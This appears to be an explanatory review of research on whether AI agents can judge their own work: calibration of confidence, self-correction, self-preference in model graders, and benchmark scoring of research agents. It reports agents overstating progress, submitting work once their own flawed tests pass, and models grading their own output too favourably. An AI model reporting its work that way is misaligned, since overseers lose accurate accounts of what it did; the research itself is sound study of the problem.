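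Suppose an overseer treats any confidence below 90% as a warning. At the end of a run, 88% of the warnings would be correct, and they would catch 76% of the failures. Halfway through, the same rule would flag almost every run, and only 64% of the flagged runs would go on to fail, compared with 62% of all runs. Li and colleagues also found that restarting after a low final estimate gave more correct answers than interrupting the agent midway, for a similar number of steps. Midway estimates were more useful in command-line work, where an agent changes files and can't drop an approach so easily, and three of the models scored between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point.

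### Judging the finished work

A discrimination of 0.85 at the end of a web search is far better than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for ordinary code reviews. The kind of work probably explains part of the difference. An agent that has searched for an hour without finding a name that fits every clue has good evidence that it failed, whereas a wrong code repair can look as finished as a right one. Seeing the results of running code may also matter. Agents in the command-line tasks ran commands and saw what happened, and the discrimination of their final estimates reached 0.79 to 0.87, while the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study could only read the code.

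Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested how tools affect a model's confidence. They gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, factual questions with and without web search, and mathematics problems with and without a code runner. They also tested the model with each tool after extra training in using it. They compared its confidence only on questions that it got wrong under every condition. On one set of factual questions, average confidence rose from 88% without search to 95% with search and the extra training. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it fell from 97% without code to 89% with code and the extra training.

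The study's explanation is that a search engine nearly always returns something, and a page that shares words with the question is easily mistaken for evidence. By contrast, a faulty program often produces an error message. But a program can run without errors and still give the wrong answer, and a model that is 89% sure of its wrong answers is badly overconfident. The largest model in the study had only seven billion parameters, and the factual questions and mathematics problems may differ in ways other than the tool they require.

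Changing the reviewer's instructions is cheaper than giving it new tools. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points in all three models and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. When all the estimates are too high, lowering them makes them look better calibrated even if the reviewer has found nothing. So the researchers checked whether the estimates fell further on failed repairs than on successful ones.

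GPT's estimates fell by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, so the instruction lowered them without making GPT better at telling the two apart. Rescaling its ordinary estimates to fit the known outcomes gave a much lower calibration error (0.01 instead of 0.30). Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Those two models seem to have found real faults, as in the OpenLibrary case, but neither model's difference between failures and successes is statistically significant.

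### Newer models

Neither of the software studies included a GPT-6 model or one from the Claude 5 generation. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models acted as embodied agents, controlling simulated bodies to carry out 100 household tasks such as finding bread and eating it. The simulator sometimes made an action fail without reporting the failure, so that a door stayed shut or a mop fell to the floor. At each step, the model listed which parts of the task were complete and which would be complete by the end, and gave the probability that each list was exactly right. Unlike in the software studies, a confident prediction of failure could therefore count as correct.

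All eight models judged the final outcome more accurately after the work than before it. Their judgement of current progress got worse as the work went on, and late in a task they overestimated it by 11 to 22 percentage points. Early in a task, an agent that assumes nothing is done yet is usually right. Later, it has to check whether each action worked and whether earlier results still hold. One agent dropped its bread and concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, which was lying in view on the floor. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 99% sure it had made progress when it picked up a mop, and 99% sure nothing had changed when it dropped the mop one step later.

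When a model wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, the forecast's accuracy fell by 27 points on average. Even so, the confidence models stated after the work distinguished right from wrong judgements fairly well, with scores of 0.69 to 0.86. Yang and colleagues suggest rescaling this confidence and using it to decide when a person should check.

Other results from autumn 2026 show overconfidence, though not in every model. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98.5% confidence on a group of 123 answers but got 83% of them right, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents on long specialised tasks predicted higher scores than they got, and that giving them more information improved their calibration.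 Agents can also be too pessimistic. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly overestimated how long a task would take them.

An agent also judges its own success when it decides to stop, even if it states no number. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 software requests, each building on the code left by the one before. On average, the agents completed 95% of the requests when they received them one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. They tended to submit their work once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake, and the next request then failed about twice as often. Telling the agents that their work had failed and giving them one chance to repair it raised the share of completed chains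 to 59%. None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Training an agent to forecast

If agents forecast badly because nothing in their training rewards good forecasts, then a reward might fix it. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried this in October with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, in ALFWorld, a household game played in text. With every action, the agent gave a probability c that the whole attempt would succeed. It made six attempts at each task, and the outcome Y (1 for success, 0 for failure) then set the reward for every estimate along the way:

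forecast reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

This reward is based on the Brier score, so an agent earns the most on average by stating the true probability. The agent also earned a reward for completing the task, and the balance between the two rewards matters. When Xuan and colleagues gave them equal weight in training a search agent, its calibration error on one set of questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. With equal weights, right and wrong answers earn the same reward if the agent states zero confidence, so it has less reason to get the answer right. A different reward, which was always higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, kept accuracy at 46% but only reduced the calibration error to 0.30.

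The success rate of Hathidara's agent stayed at about 20%, while its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of that improvement came from learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always gave 6% would have had almost no calibration error, like model C with its constant 60%.

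Discrimination did improve in the first three steps, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. An agent can raise this score by recognising which tasks are too hard for it, or which of several attempts at the same task is going well. Hathidara measured the second ability separately, by comparing successful attempts only with failed attempts at the same task, and found no detectable improvement in ALFWorld. The comparison used between 7 and 13 tasks for each version of the reward, so it could have missed a modest gain. In TextWorld, a text adventure game, the agent got better at telling attempts apart in the first three steps, but not over the whole game.

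The same distinction may explain some of the good discrimination in the household tests, where the tasks ranged from a single gesture to several goals in a fixed order. A model could discriminate well there by recognising which tasks were hard. Such a forecast would help the researcher with the leaf classifier choose which jobs to hand over, but she could not use it to check whether tonight's run had gone wrong.

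## Can a model find its own mistakes and grade its own work fairly?

If the estimate were low, the researcher would know that the night's run may have failed, but not what went wrong. To correct its work without her, the agent has to notice an error, locate it and repair it. Many tests of self-correction record only whether the final answer improved, so they can't show which of these steps the model managed.

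### Noticing, locating and repairing

Suppose again that test photographs have accidentally ended up in the leaf agent's training folder. The agent notices the error if it concludes that its score is implausibly high. It locates the error by tracing the score to the faulty line of code, and repairs it by removing the copies and training again. An agent can also remove an error it never noticed, for example by starting over without repeating the mistake.

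*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured separately how often models recognised and repaired their own mistakes on 500 school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but repaired only 26.8% of them when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and repaired 29.1%. When Li gave the models a location for each error, repair rates fell to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku, perhaps because the locations came from the models themselves and were often wrong. Both models are old, and the recognition figures cover only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

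Current models can locate errors well, at least in others' work. In November 2026, *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* used GPT-6 Astra to find the faulty passages in other models' reasoning and write a minimal repair for each. GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed 48 of these passages and confirmed 42 as real errors and 33 of the 42 repairs as correct. After weighting for the sampling method, the rates were about 90% and 85%. However, Astra received only solutions that had ended in a wrong answer, so the study didn't test whether it could tell that a solution contained an error. The reviewing model also came from the same company as Astra.

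*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models located their own errors more accurately when they had written their reasoning as separate steps, and that larger models were better at this than small ones. If a model points to a step after the real error, its new attempt builds on the faulty part.

### A second attempt with and without the answer key

Early studies reported large gains from asking a model to review and revise its answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of these gains depended on the answer key, because the evaluators had checked each answer against it and stopped the revision as soon as the answer was right. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with up to two rounds of revision, first with the key and then without it.

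| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with key | Revised twice, without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key identifies the model's wrong answers and prevents it from changing right ones. Even random guessing would look like self-correction under these rules. The common-sense questions have five options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would fix half of them in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, nearly as high as the model got by revising.

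When GPT-3.5 reviewed its mathematics answers without the answer key, it changed more from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Reviewing also takes computation that an evaluator could use in other ways. Copies of a GPT-3.5 model that debated their answers, using nine responses per problem, solved 83.0% of the mathematics problems. When nine answers were generated independently instead, the majority answer was correct on 88.2%.

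A program's output can serve the same purpose as the answer key. An agent can learn from a failed software test that its code is wrong, and often where. This helps produce working code, but the improvement reflects both the model and the test. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction works on tasks with reliable external feedback, and that large-scale fine-tuning can also make it work.

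The 2023 result no longer holds for every task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five newer models revised their answers without an answer key, tools or other help. The largest gains came on SAT problems, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the formulas. But on a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

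Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote, so some of the gains may come from the extra attempt. This is a particular concern on hard multiple-choice questions, where DeepSeek V3.1's score rose from 13.5% to 20.0%. When so few answers are right, switching options at random would also raise the score. The SAT result is more convincing, because random switching would have changed many right answers to wrong ones.

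### The same error in the model's text and in the user's

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by planting the same error either in the user's message or in a prewritten opening to the model's reply, which the model then continued. For example, a model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when the user made it, but ended its reply without comment when the statement was planted in its own reply.

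Tsui calls the difference a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but 20% of the time after its own, has a blind spot of 75%, the relative drop in accuracy. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Adding "Wait" after an error planted in a model's own output reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct their errors.

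Tsui traces the problem to training data. In most collections of example conversations, the typical reply contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that mark a change of mind. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 such examples cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. One of them, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, recovered from 91.6% of the mathematics errors planted in its own text and 88.9% of those planted in the user's.

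Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, because the model might not make those errors itself. Tsui also showed models errors they had made and failed to correct, but presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models may therefore lack the knowledge to catch most of their real errors, in which case attributing the errors to someone else won't help.

A correct final answer can also hide a model's failure to reject an error in its reasoning. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong intermediate result in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. They then presented the identical text labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or a note in the system's memory. In ten of twelve combinations of model and subject, the most effective label raised explicit rejections of the error by 23 to 93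 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate on mathematics rose from 53% to 93%. But final answers barely changed, because the models often recomputed the right result without mentioning the wrong one. Each combination had only 30 tasks, all chosen because the model had earlier let the error pass, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

Results for reasoning models vary. In a small check by Chen, Su and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rejected the planted error every time, whatever its label. Qwen3-30B rejected it in 53% of cases when it was in the model's own reasoning and 83% when it was in a memory note. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models from the R1 family reached the right answer to school mathematics problems in 55% to 78% of cases while a planted error stayed in their reasoning, but openly corrected the error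 in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, a small model, openly corrected 42.7% of these errors, and 81.9% on harder competition problems. An uncorrected error in a research agent's notes could still mislead a later step or a reader.

### Confidence in an answer presented as the user's

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The researchers presented the same answer either as the model's own or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer was presented as their own, the opposite of what would be expected if they were mainly flattering the user.

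Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the average calibration error across the six models by 0.10 when the researchers measured P(True), by 0.18 when they asked for a percentage, and by 0.26 when they asked for a phrase between "very low" and "very high". The paper's summary reports the last figure as "up to 26%", which means an absolute reduction of 26 points, not a relative reduction of about a quarter. For GPT-5.2, the differences were between 0.08 and 0.11.

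The test overstates how much relabelling helps with answers a model chose itself. For every question, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options as the model's answer, so three-quarters of the "own" answers were wrong and any general drop in confidence would have improved calibration. When the models judged answers to open questions, the average improvement was smaller, between 0.06 and 0.18 depending on the test and how the models were asked. Correct and incorrect answers also received similar confidence, so relabelling, like rescaling, lowers inflated confidence but doesn't help identify which answers to check.

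### Measuring self-preference

A model grading answers may also prefer its own work to equally good or better work by others. To measure this self-preference, an evaluator gives a judging model two answers to the same request, one by the judge and one by another model, and asks which is better. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the evaluator asks again with the order swapped and averages the results. The evaluator also leaves out the models' names.

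A model may recognise its own text even when names are hidden. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked self-preference to this ability in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) suggests a simpler cause, which is that a judge favours familiar text, the kind it would have been likely to write, whether or not it recognises the author.

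Panickssery and colleagues looked for bias in how a judge scored its own outputs compared with those of other models. As *Play Favorites* (2025) objects, this comparison can mistake good work for bias. Suppose models A and B each write 100 reports on the same experiments, and A, acting as judge, prefers its own report 70 times. A might be biased, or it might write better reports. An outside standard, such as a panel of experts, can separate the two:

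self-preference = share of wins the judge gives itself − share of wins the outside standard gives it

If the panel also prefers A's report 70 times, the difference is zero and A has no overall bias. If the panel prefers it only 55 times, A has given itself 15 undeserved wins.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 500 requests from each of three datasets. They used the combined verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the outside standard. In one pairing, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. The outside standard favored Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself and Llama had overrated itself by 4.5 points. Comparing the two judges only with each other would have suggested that Qwen was the biased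 one.

Those differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the standard. The three-model panel agreed with human judges on 74% of the 100 pairs that both assessed, although the overall win rates were close, at 66% and 63%. A panel of models could also share a judge's bias toward a certain writing style. Style does seem to matter, since the self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points when the researchers had another model rewrite all the answers in one style. Reasoning training did not remove the bias. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning favoured its own answers by 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

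This measure can also make an incompetent judge look biased. *Beyond the Surface* reports a self-preference of 41.7 points for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B against a much stronger model. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answer half the time, so if it deserved to win only 8% of the time, it would appear to favour itself by 42 points. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a control that compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a similarly wrong answer from another model of about the same ability. If the rates are equal, the judge is making mistakes on hard questions, and there is no evidence that it favours itself.

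A model that is better at judging quality won't necessarily grade its own work fairly. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that several leading models recognised quality well but still strongly favoured their own output. Epoch AI has seen the same bias in research tasks, where models preferred their own output to better human work.

However, self-preference doesn't explain the overconfidence in software repairs, because the estimates were too high whichever model had written the repair. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own repairs 23 points more likely to succeed than those of other models, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's repairs 19 points more likely to succeed than its own. Some of this preference for GPT's repairs was justified, since they succeeded more often than those of the other two models.

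### When a model's own grade is usable

A grade is useful if accepting only the work that passes leaves the user with better work than accepting everything. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure this as

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right and then checks its own answers. If it accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points over the original 60%. If it accepts 54 right answers and 36 wrong ones, 60% of the accepted answers are right, so the gain is zero. The checker's accuracy alone would be misleading, because on a test where 95% of the answers are right, a checker that accepts everything is 95% accurate but its gain is zero.

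Lu and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks and found the smallest gains when a model checked its own answers and the largest when it checked those of a different model family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Stronger reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. One likely reason is that they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models did so in 1% to 2%.

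The gains also depend on the type of task. Finding values that satisfy a long logical formula can take an enormous search, but checking proposed values takes only one pass through the formula. The same is true of Sudoku. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on these puzzles and on mathematics than on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. Stav and colleagues found this pattern within a single benchmark, where revision helped most on tasks that other models had rated as easy to verify and least on tasks such as recommending a film.

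The leaf agent can test some parts of its work but not others. It can check its accuracy figure by running the saved classifier again, and it can use a short script to look for files that appear in both the training and test sets. These checks make its judgement on those two points useful. It has no such test for whether the new training method is a worthwhile idea or the report is well argued, so its own grades for these deserve little weight. A tool also provides evidence only about what it tests, so the script would find exact copies of a photograph but miss two different photographs of the same plant.

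## How is a research project turned into a test with a score?

The leaf agent can check its accuracy figure but not whether its idea is worthwhile. Evaluators have the same difficulty when they grade research, so they choose projects whose results they can check. In some benchmarks, the agent has to improve a number, such as a classifier's accuracy. In others, it has to reach an already published result. Some of the longest tests give it the raw data and plan of a whole study, and a program compares its output with the original study's. Each design makes grading possible by making some decisions for the agent.

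### Improving a measured quantity

In the overnight leaf job, the agent tries to raise its score on hidden photographs. MLE-bench, from 2024, sets the same kind of task using 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. Such competitions are easy to grade, but Starace, Jaffe and colleagues objected in *PaperBench* (2025) that many were dated and fairly simple compared with current machine-learning research. Agents also try to raise a measured score in RE-Bench and PostTrainBench.

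Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) designed the tasks in *ResearchGym* to require a new idea. They took five papers from 2025 conferences and kept each paper's datasets, scoring scripts and older methods, but removed the method the paper proposed. The agent had to beat the older methods without access to web pages about the paper. An agent running GPT-5 beat the strongest older method in one of 15 runs. That run also beat the published method on one of the task's two measures, but the agent's best result on the other measure was below that of the strongest older method.

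To find out whether the agent lacked ideas or could not carry them out, the researchers gave it a short description of the missing method. On a task about splitting materials-science text into tokens, the agent's score rose from at most 49% of the published result to 83%. It still did not beat the older methods on any task. On a reinforcement-learning task, its plan described the idea correctly, but the program it wrote never produced any training data. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution was the larger obstacle. The evidence comes from a few runs with a model now well behind the best.

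### Putting different tasks on one scale

One task might measure accuracy and another the speed of a program, so their raw scores can't be averaged. A common solution is to express each result as a share of the improvement that a known good method achieves:

normalised score = (agent − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

Suppose a baseline method classifies 60% of images correctly, a published method 80% and the agent's method 75%. The agent's normalised score is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75, so it achieved three-quarters of the published improvement. A score of 0 means the agent's method did no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it did worse.

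Garikaparthi and colleagues instead divide the agent's score by the published one. That gives 75/80 = 0.94, and an agent that returned the baseline unchanged would get 0.75. On one of their tasks, learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best accuracy was 80.4%, against 86.8% for the older baseline method and 88.0% for the published one. Dividing gives 0.91, which looks close to success, but subtracting the baseline gives −5.0.

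Subtracting the baseline makes the score unstable when the published method is only slightly better than the older one. In the single successful run, the agent scored 0.589, compared with 0.448 for the older method and 0.463 for the published one. Its normalised score would be 9.4, enough to dominate an average over five tasks.

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a benchmark from September 2026, limits such extremes with a curve. If u is the agent's progress as a multiple of the reference method's, the reward is

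reward = u / (1 + u)

Matching the reference scores 0.5, and no result can score more than 1. For accuracy, progress depends on the share of errors removed, since going from 85% to 95% is usually harder than going from 10% to 20%. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the improvement by the full range of the measure, which is 100 points for accuracy. The table shows what the same three methods would score on each scale.

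| Scale | Baseline (60%) | Agent (75%) | Published method (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline to reference | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Garikaparthi and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Bespoke Labs | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Zou and colleagues | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

### Progress over 24 hours

AutoResearchExam has 29 machine-learning tasks and gives the agent 24 hours for each. The agent can submit as often as it likes and gets a validation score each time, computed on data set aside for feedback. It never sees its score on the hidden test data. Separating the two scores addresses the problem in the leaf agent's forty experiments, where the best visible score was partly luck. If the validation score rises and the hidden score doesn't, the agent has only fitted its work to the feedback.

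The main result is the average hidden reward over the whole period:

average reward = Σ (r_i × Δt_i) / T

Here r_i is the hidden reward of the agent's best submission so far, as judged by validation score, Δt_i is how long it remained the best, and T is the total time. Suppose one agent has a reward of 0 for the first six hours, 0.4 for the next twelve, and 0.6 for the last six. Its average is (0 × 6 + 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 6) / 24 = 0.35. A second agent that reaches 0.5 after two hours and never improves averages 0.46, so it ranks higher even though the first agent ended with the better solution.

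Which model scores higher can therefore depend on the length of the test. GPT-6 Astra had better solutions on average for about the first three hours, and Claude Fable 5.1 had better ones after that. By hour 22, Fable 5.1 also had a narrow lead in the average over time. Agents on AutoResearchExam generally kept improving throughout the 24 hours, whereas the GPT-5 agent on ResearchGym levelled off after about nine hours.

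None of these benchmarks requires the agent to choose the problem or explain why a method works. An agent can also gain points without a new idea by tuning settings, such as how fast a model learns. Bespoke Labs had a model classify 200 rounds of work by each agent. The model found only tuning in 55.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's rounds and 7.0% of Fable 5.1's, though some agents may tune between submissions, which this count would miss.

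### Reproducing a published paper

An accuracy score covers only one number, but a paper usually makes several claims, each supported by experiments. In PaperBench, an agent is given one of 20 machine-learning papers from 2024 and must write code that reproduces the paper's results without using the original code. The evaluators then run the agent's code on a fresh machine, so the agent can't get credit for results it merely typed into a file.

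Few attempts reproduce everything, so the benchmark gives partial credit. For each paper, Starace and colleagues worked with one of its authors to write a tree-shaped rubric. They split the paper into its main contributions, then split those again until an expert could check each criterion in under 15 minutes. The 20 papers have 8,316 criteria in total. Each criterion is a pass or a fail, and the mark for every larger part is the weighted average of the marks below it. A criterion that makes up half of a part worth a third of the total therefore counts for one-sixth.

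Some criteria concern whether the agent wrote the right code, some whether the code ran, and some whether the results match. Suppose a paper claims that a new training method lets a leaf classifier learn from half as many photographs. A short rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the new method is correct | 0.30 | Pass |
| Code for the standard method is correct | 0.20 | Pass |
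| Both methods run on training sets of five sizes | 0.20 | Fail |
| The new method needs half as many photographs | 0.30 | Fail |

The agent earns 0.50 without finding out whether the claim is true. The weights are also a matter of judgement. If the designer had given the last criterion a weight of 0.60 and reduced the others in proportion, the same work would have earned 0.29.

Real scores show the same effect. OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% on the full benchmark and 43.4% on a cheaper version that graded only the code. The 24.4% also depended on a harness that kept the agent from ending its run early. With the standard harness, o1 scored 13.2%, and the best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%.

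### Checking the model that grades

Grading one PaperBench attempt by hand took experts tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a model instead. To check its accuracy, they made partial replications of five papers, had people mark every criterion, and compared the model's marks with the human ones. The model they chose, o3-mini, matched the human marks on 83% of criteria, compared with 48% for random marking. Its F1 score, which also accounts for wrong passes and wrong fails, was 0.83. The larger o1 had an F1 score of 0.84 but cost $830 per attempt, compared with about $66 for o3-mini.

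Agreement of 83% on single criteria doesn't guarantee an accurate total. Suppose the grader is wrong about 17% of the criteria that deserve a pass and 17% of those that deserve a fail. A submission that deserves 20% would get 0.20 × 0.83 + 0.80 × 0.17, or about 30%, because it has far more criteria that could be wrongly passed than wrongly failed. Real errors may be less evenly spread, but averaging over hundreds of criteria won't remove them. The check also covered few papers, and Starace and colleagues left tests on submissions designed to fool the grader for later work.

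A change of grader can also change the scores. AstaBench is a collection of more than 2,400 research problems from Ai2, a research institute in Seattle. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that the developers of two grading models withdrew them, and that one of the replacements was stricter about fabricated results and unfinished code, so Ai2 marked the earlier entries again. The new grader is a Claude model, and a Claude model also has the highest score on the tasks this grader marks. Ai2 mentions this as a caveat, which is reasonable because models often favour their own output.

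### Reaching a published result without the paper

PaperBench tests whether an agent can follow a paper, but in *ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the agent never sees the paper and has to work out how to do the study itself. The benchmark has 40 tasks in 10 fields, including astronomy, chemistry, energy and neuroscience. For each task, experts chose a published paper, rewrote its question as an instruction, and collected the raw data and some related papers. In one task, the agent has to set limits on the properties of hypothetical low-mass particles, using thousands of estimates of the mass and spin of two black holes.

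The agent designs the analysis, runs it and writes a report with figures. GPT-5.1 then marks the report against a weighted rubric based on the hidden paper. A score of 50 means the evidence is as strong as the paper's, and higher scores, up to 100, are for work that goes beyond the paper.

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had the highest average score of the seven agents, at 21.5. Its average ranged from 5.5 in neuroscience to 32.3 in physics. Taking the highest score any agent got on each task would raise the overall average only to about 25, since the agents tended to struggle with the same tasks.

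In 280 runs, the most common problems were an experimental design that differed from the paper's, evidence that didn't match, and a missing central finding. Crashes caused a minority of the failures. In one physics task, agents had to estimate how accurately a quantum processor runs random circuits. One agent, OpenClaw, found the most obvious trend, that accuracy falls as circuits get longer, and scored 40 and 47 on the two criteria most closely related to it. But it omitted several checks by other methods and a model that predicts accuracy from each operation's error rate. Its total score of 27.45 was the highest of any agent on that task.

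The reports looked better than they were. All seven agents scored above 70 on a separate scale for professionalism, but scores on that scale had little relation to the rubric scores.

However, a design can differ from the paper's without being wrong. Two competent scientists may analyse the same data differently, and a rubric based on one paper will tend to favour that paper's choices. The designers say that the paper is a reference study, not an answer key, but their error counts don't separate bad methods from reasonable alternatives. Some of the gap between 21.5 and 50 may therefore reflect disagreement with the paper rather than failure.

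### Testing a claim on new data

A benchmark built only from successful studies also rewards an agent that assumes the published result is right. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tested on new data. Of these, 20 held up and 19 failed, so an agent that always answered that the claim held up would be right 51% of the time. The agent also has to preregister its plan, meaning write it down before running the analysis, which makes it harder to choose a method based on its results. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) presents both features as ways of testing the research process as well as its outcome.

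GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team on 30 of the 39 claims and o3 on 26, a difference that could be luck. But o3 got the higher rubric mark for interpreting its results, 94.5 to GPT-5's 91.3, so an evaluator looking only at the rubric would have picked o3.

Finding new data was much harder than analysing it. Of the 19 studies that relied on data available online, GPT-5 found at least one required source for 12 and every required source for only three. The benchmark supplies the right data before the analysis begins, so an early failure doesn't affect the later stages. GPT-5's 77% is therefore its success rate when given the data, and in the main test it also had the human team's code. Without the code, its verdicts matched the human ones less often.

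### Carrying out a whole study

Koch, Wassie and colleagues' *BixBench3* (2026) gives an agent the question, methods and raw data of a published computational biology study, as a scientist delegating the analysis might, and requires it to produce the data files on which the findings rest. The benchmark has 20 studies with 138 files in total. In a typical analysis, the agent starts with raw genetic sequences, measures how active each gene is, compares this activity between two groups, and then looks for biological processes that involve the genes that differ.

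A program scores each file for similarity to the published version. The pass mark is 0.80, which Koch and colleagues set after biologists judged how similar a file must be to keep its main biological meaning. The benchmark score is the average share of files that pass. In August 2026 the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 48%. By late November, Gemini 4 Argon led the public leaderboard, Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), with 52.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 51.5%.

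In the August tests, an average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. Agents passed 36% of files on studies with less than 100 gigabytes of data, but only 10% on larger ones. They also did worst on files that required the longest chains of analysis. The pass rate was 30% for files made directly from the raw data, rose to 44% for those one step further on, and fell to 24% for those beyond that. Some failures had little to do with biology. Claude Opus 5 did well on most studies, but its average fell to 41%, partly because it put files in the wrong format on three studies.

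BixBench3 prescribes the methods because its grader is a program. If the agent could choose its own methods, it might pick a valid alternative and fail because its numbers differed from the published ones. The drawback is that the score doesn't measure whether an agent can decide which analyses to do.

GeneBench-Pro tests more of that skill. Its 129 problems in genetics and medicine come with little guidance and possibly faulty data, and each requires 3 to 13 interdependent statistical decisions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of them, compared with its 48% on BixBench3. But the two benchmarks also differ in their data and scoring, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of guidance.

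### Taking away the instructions

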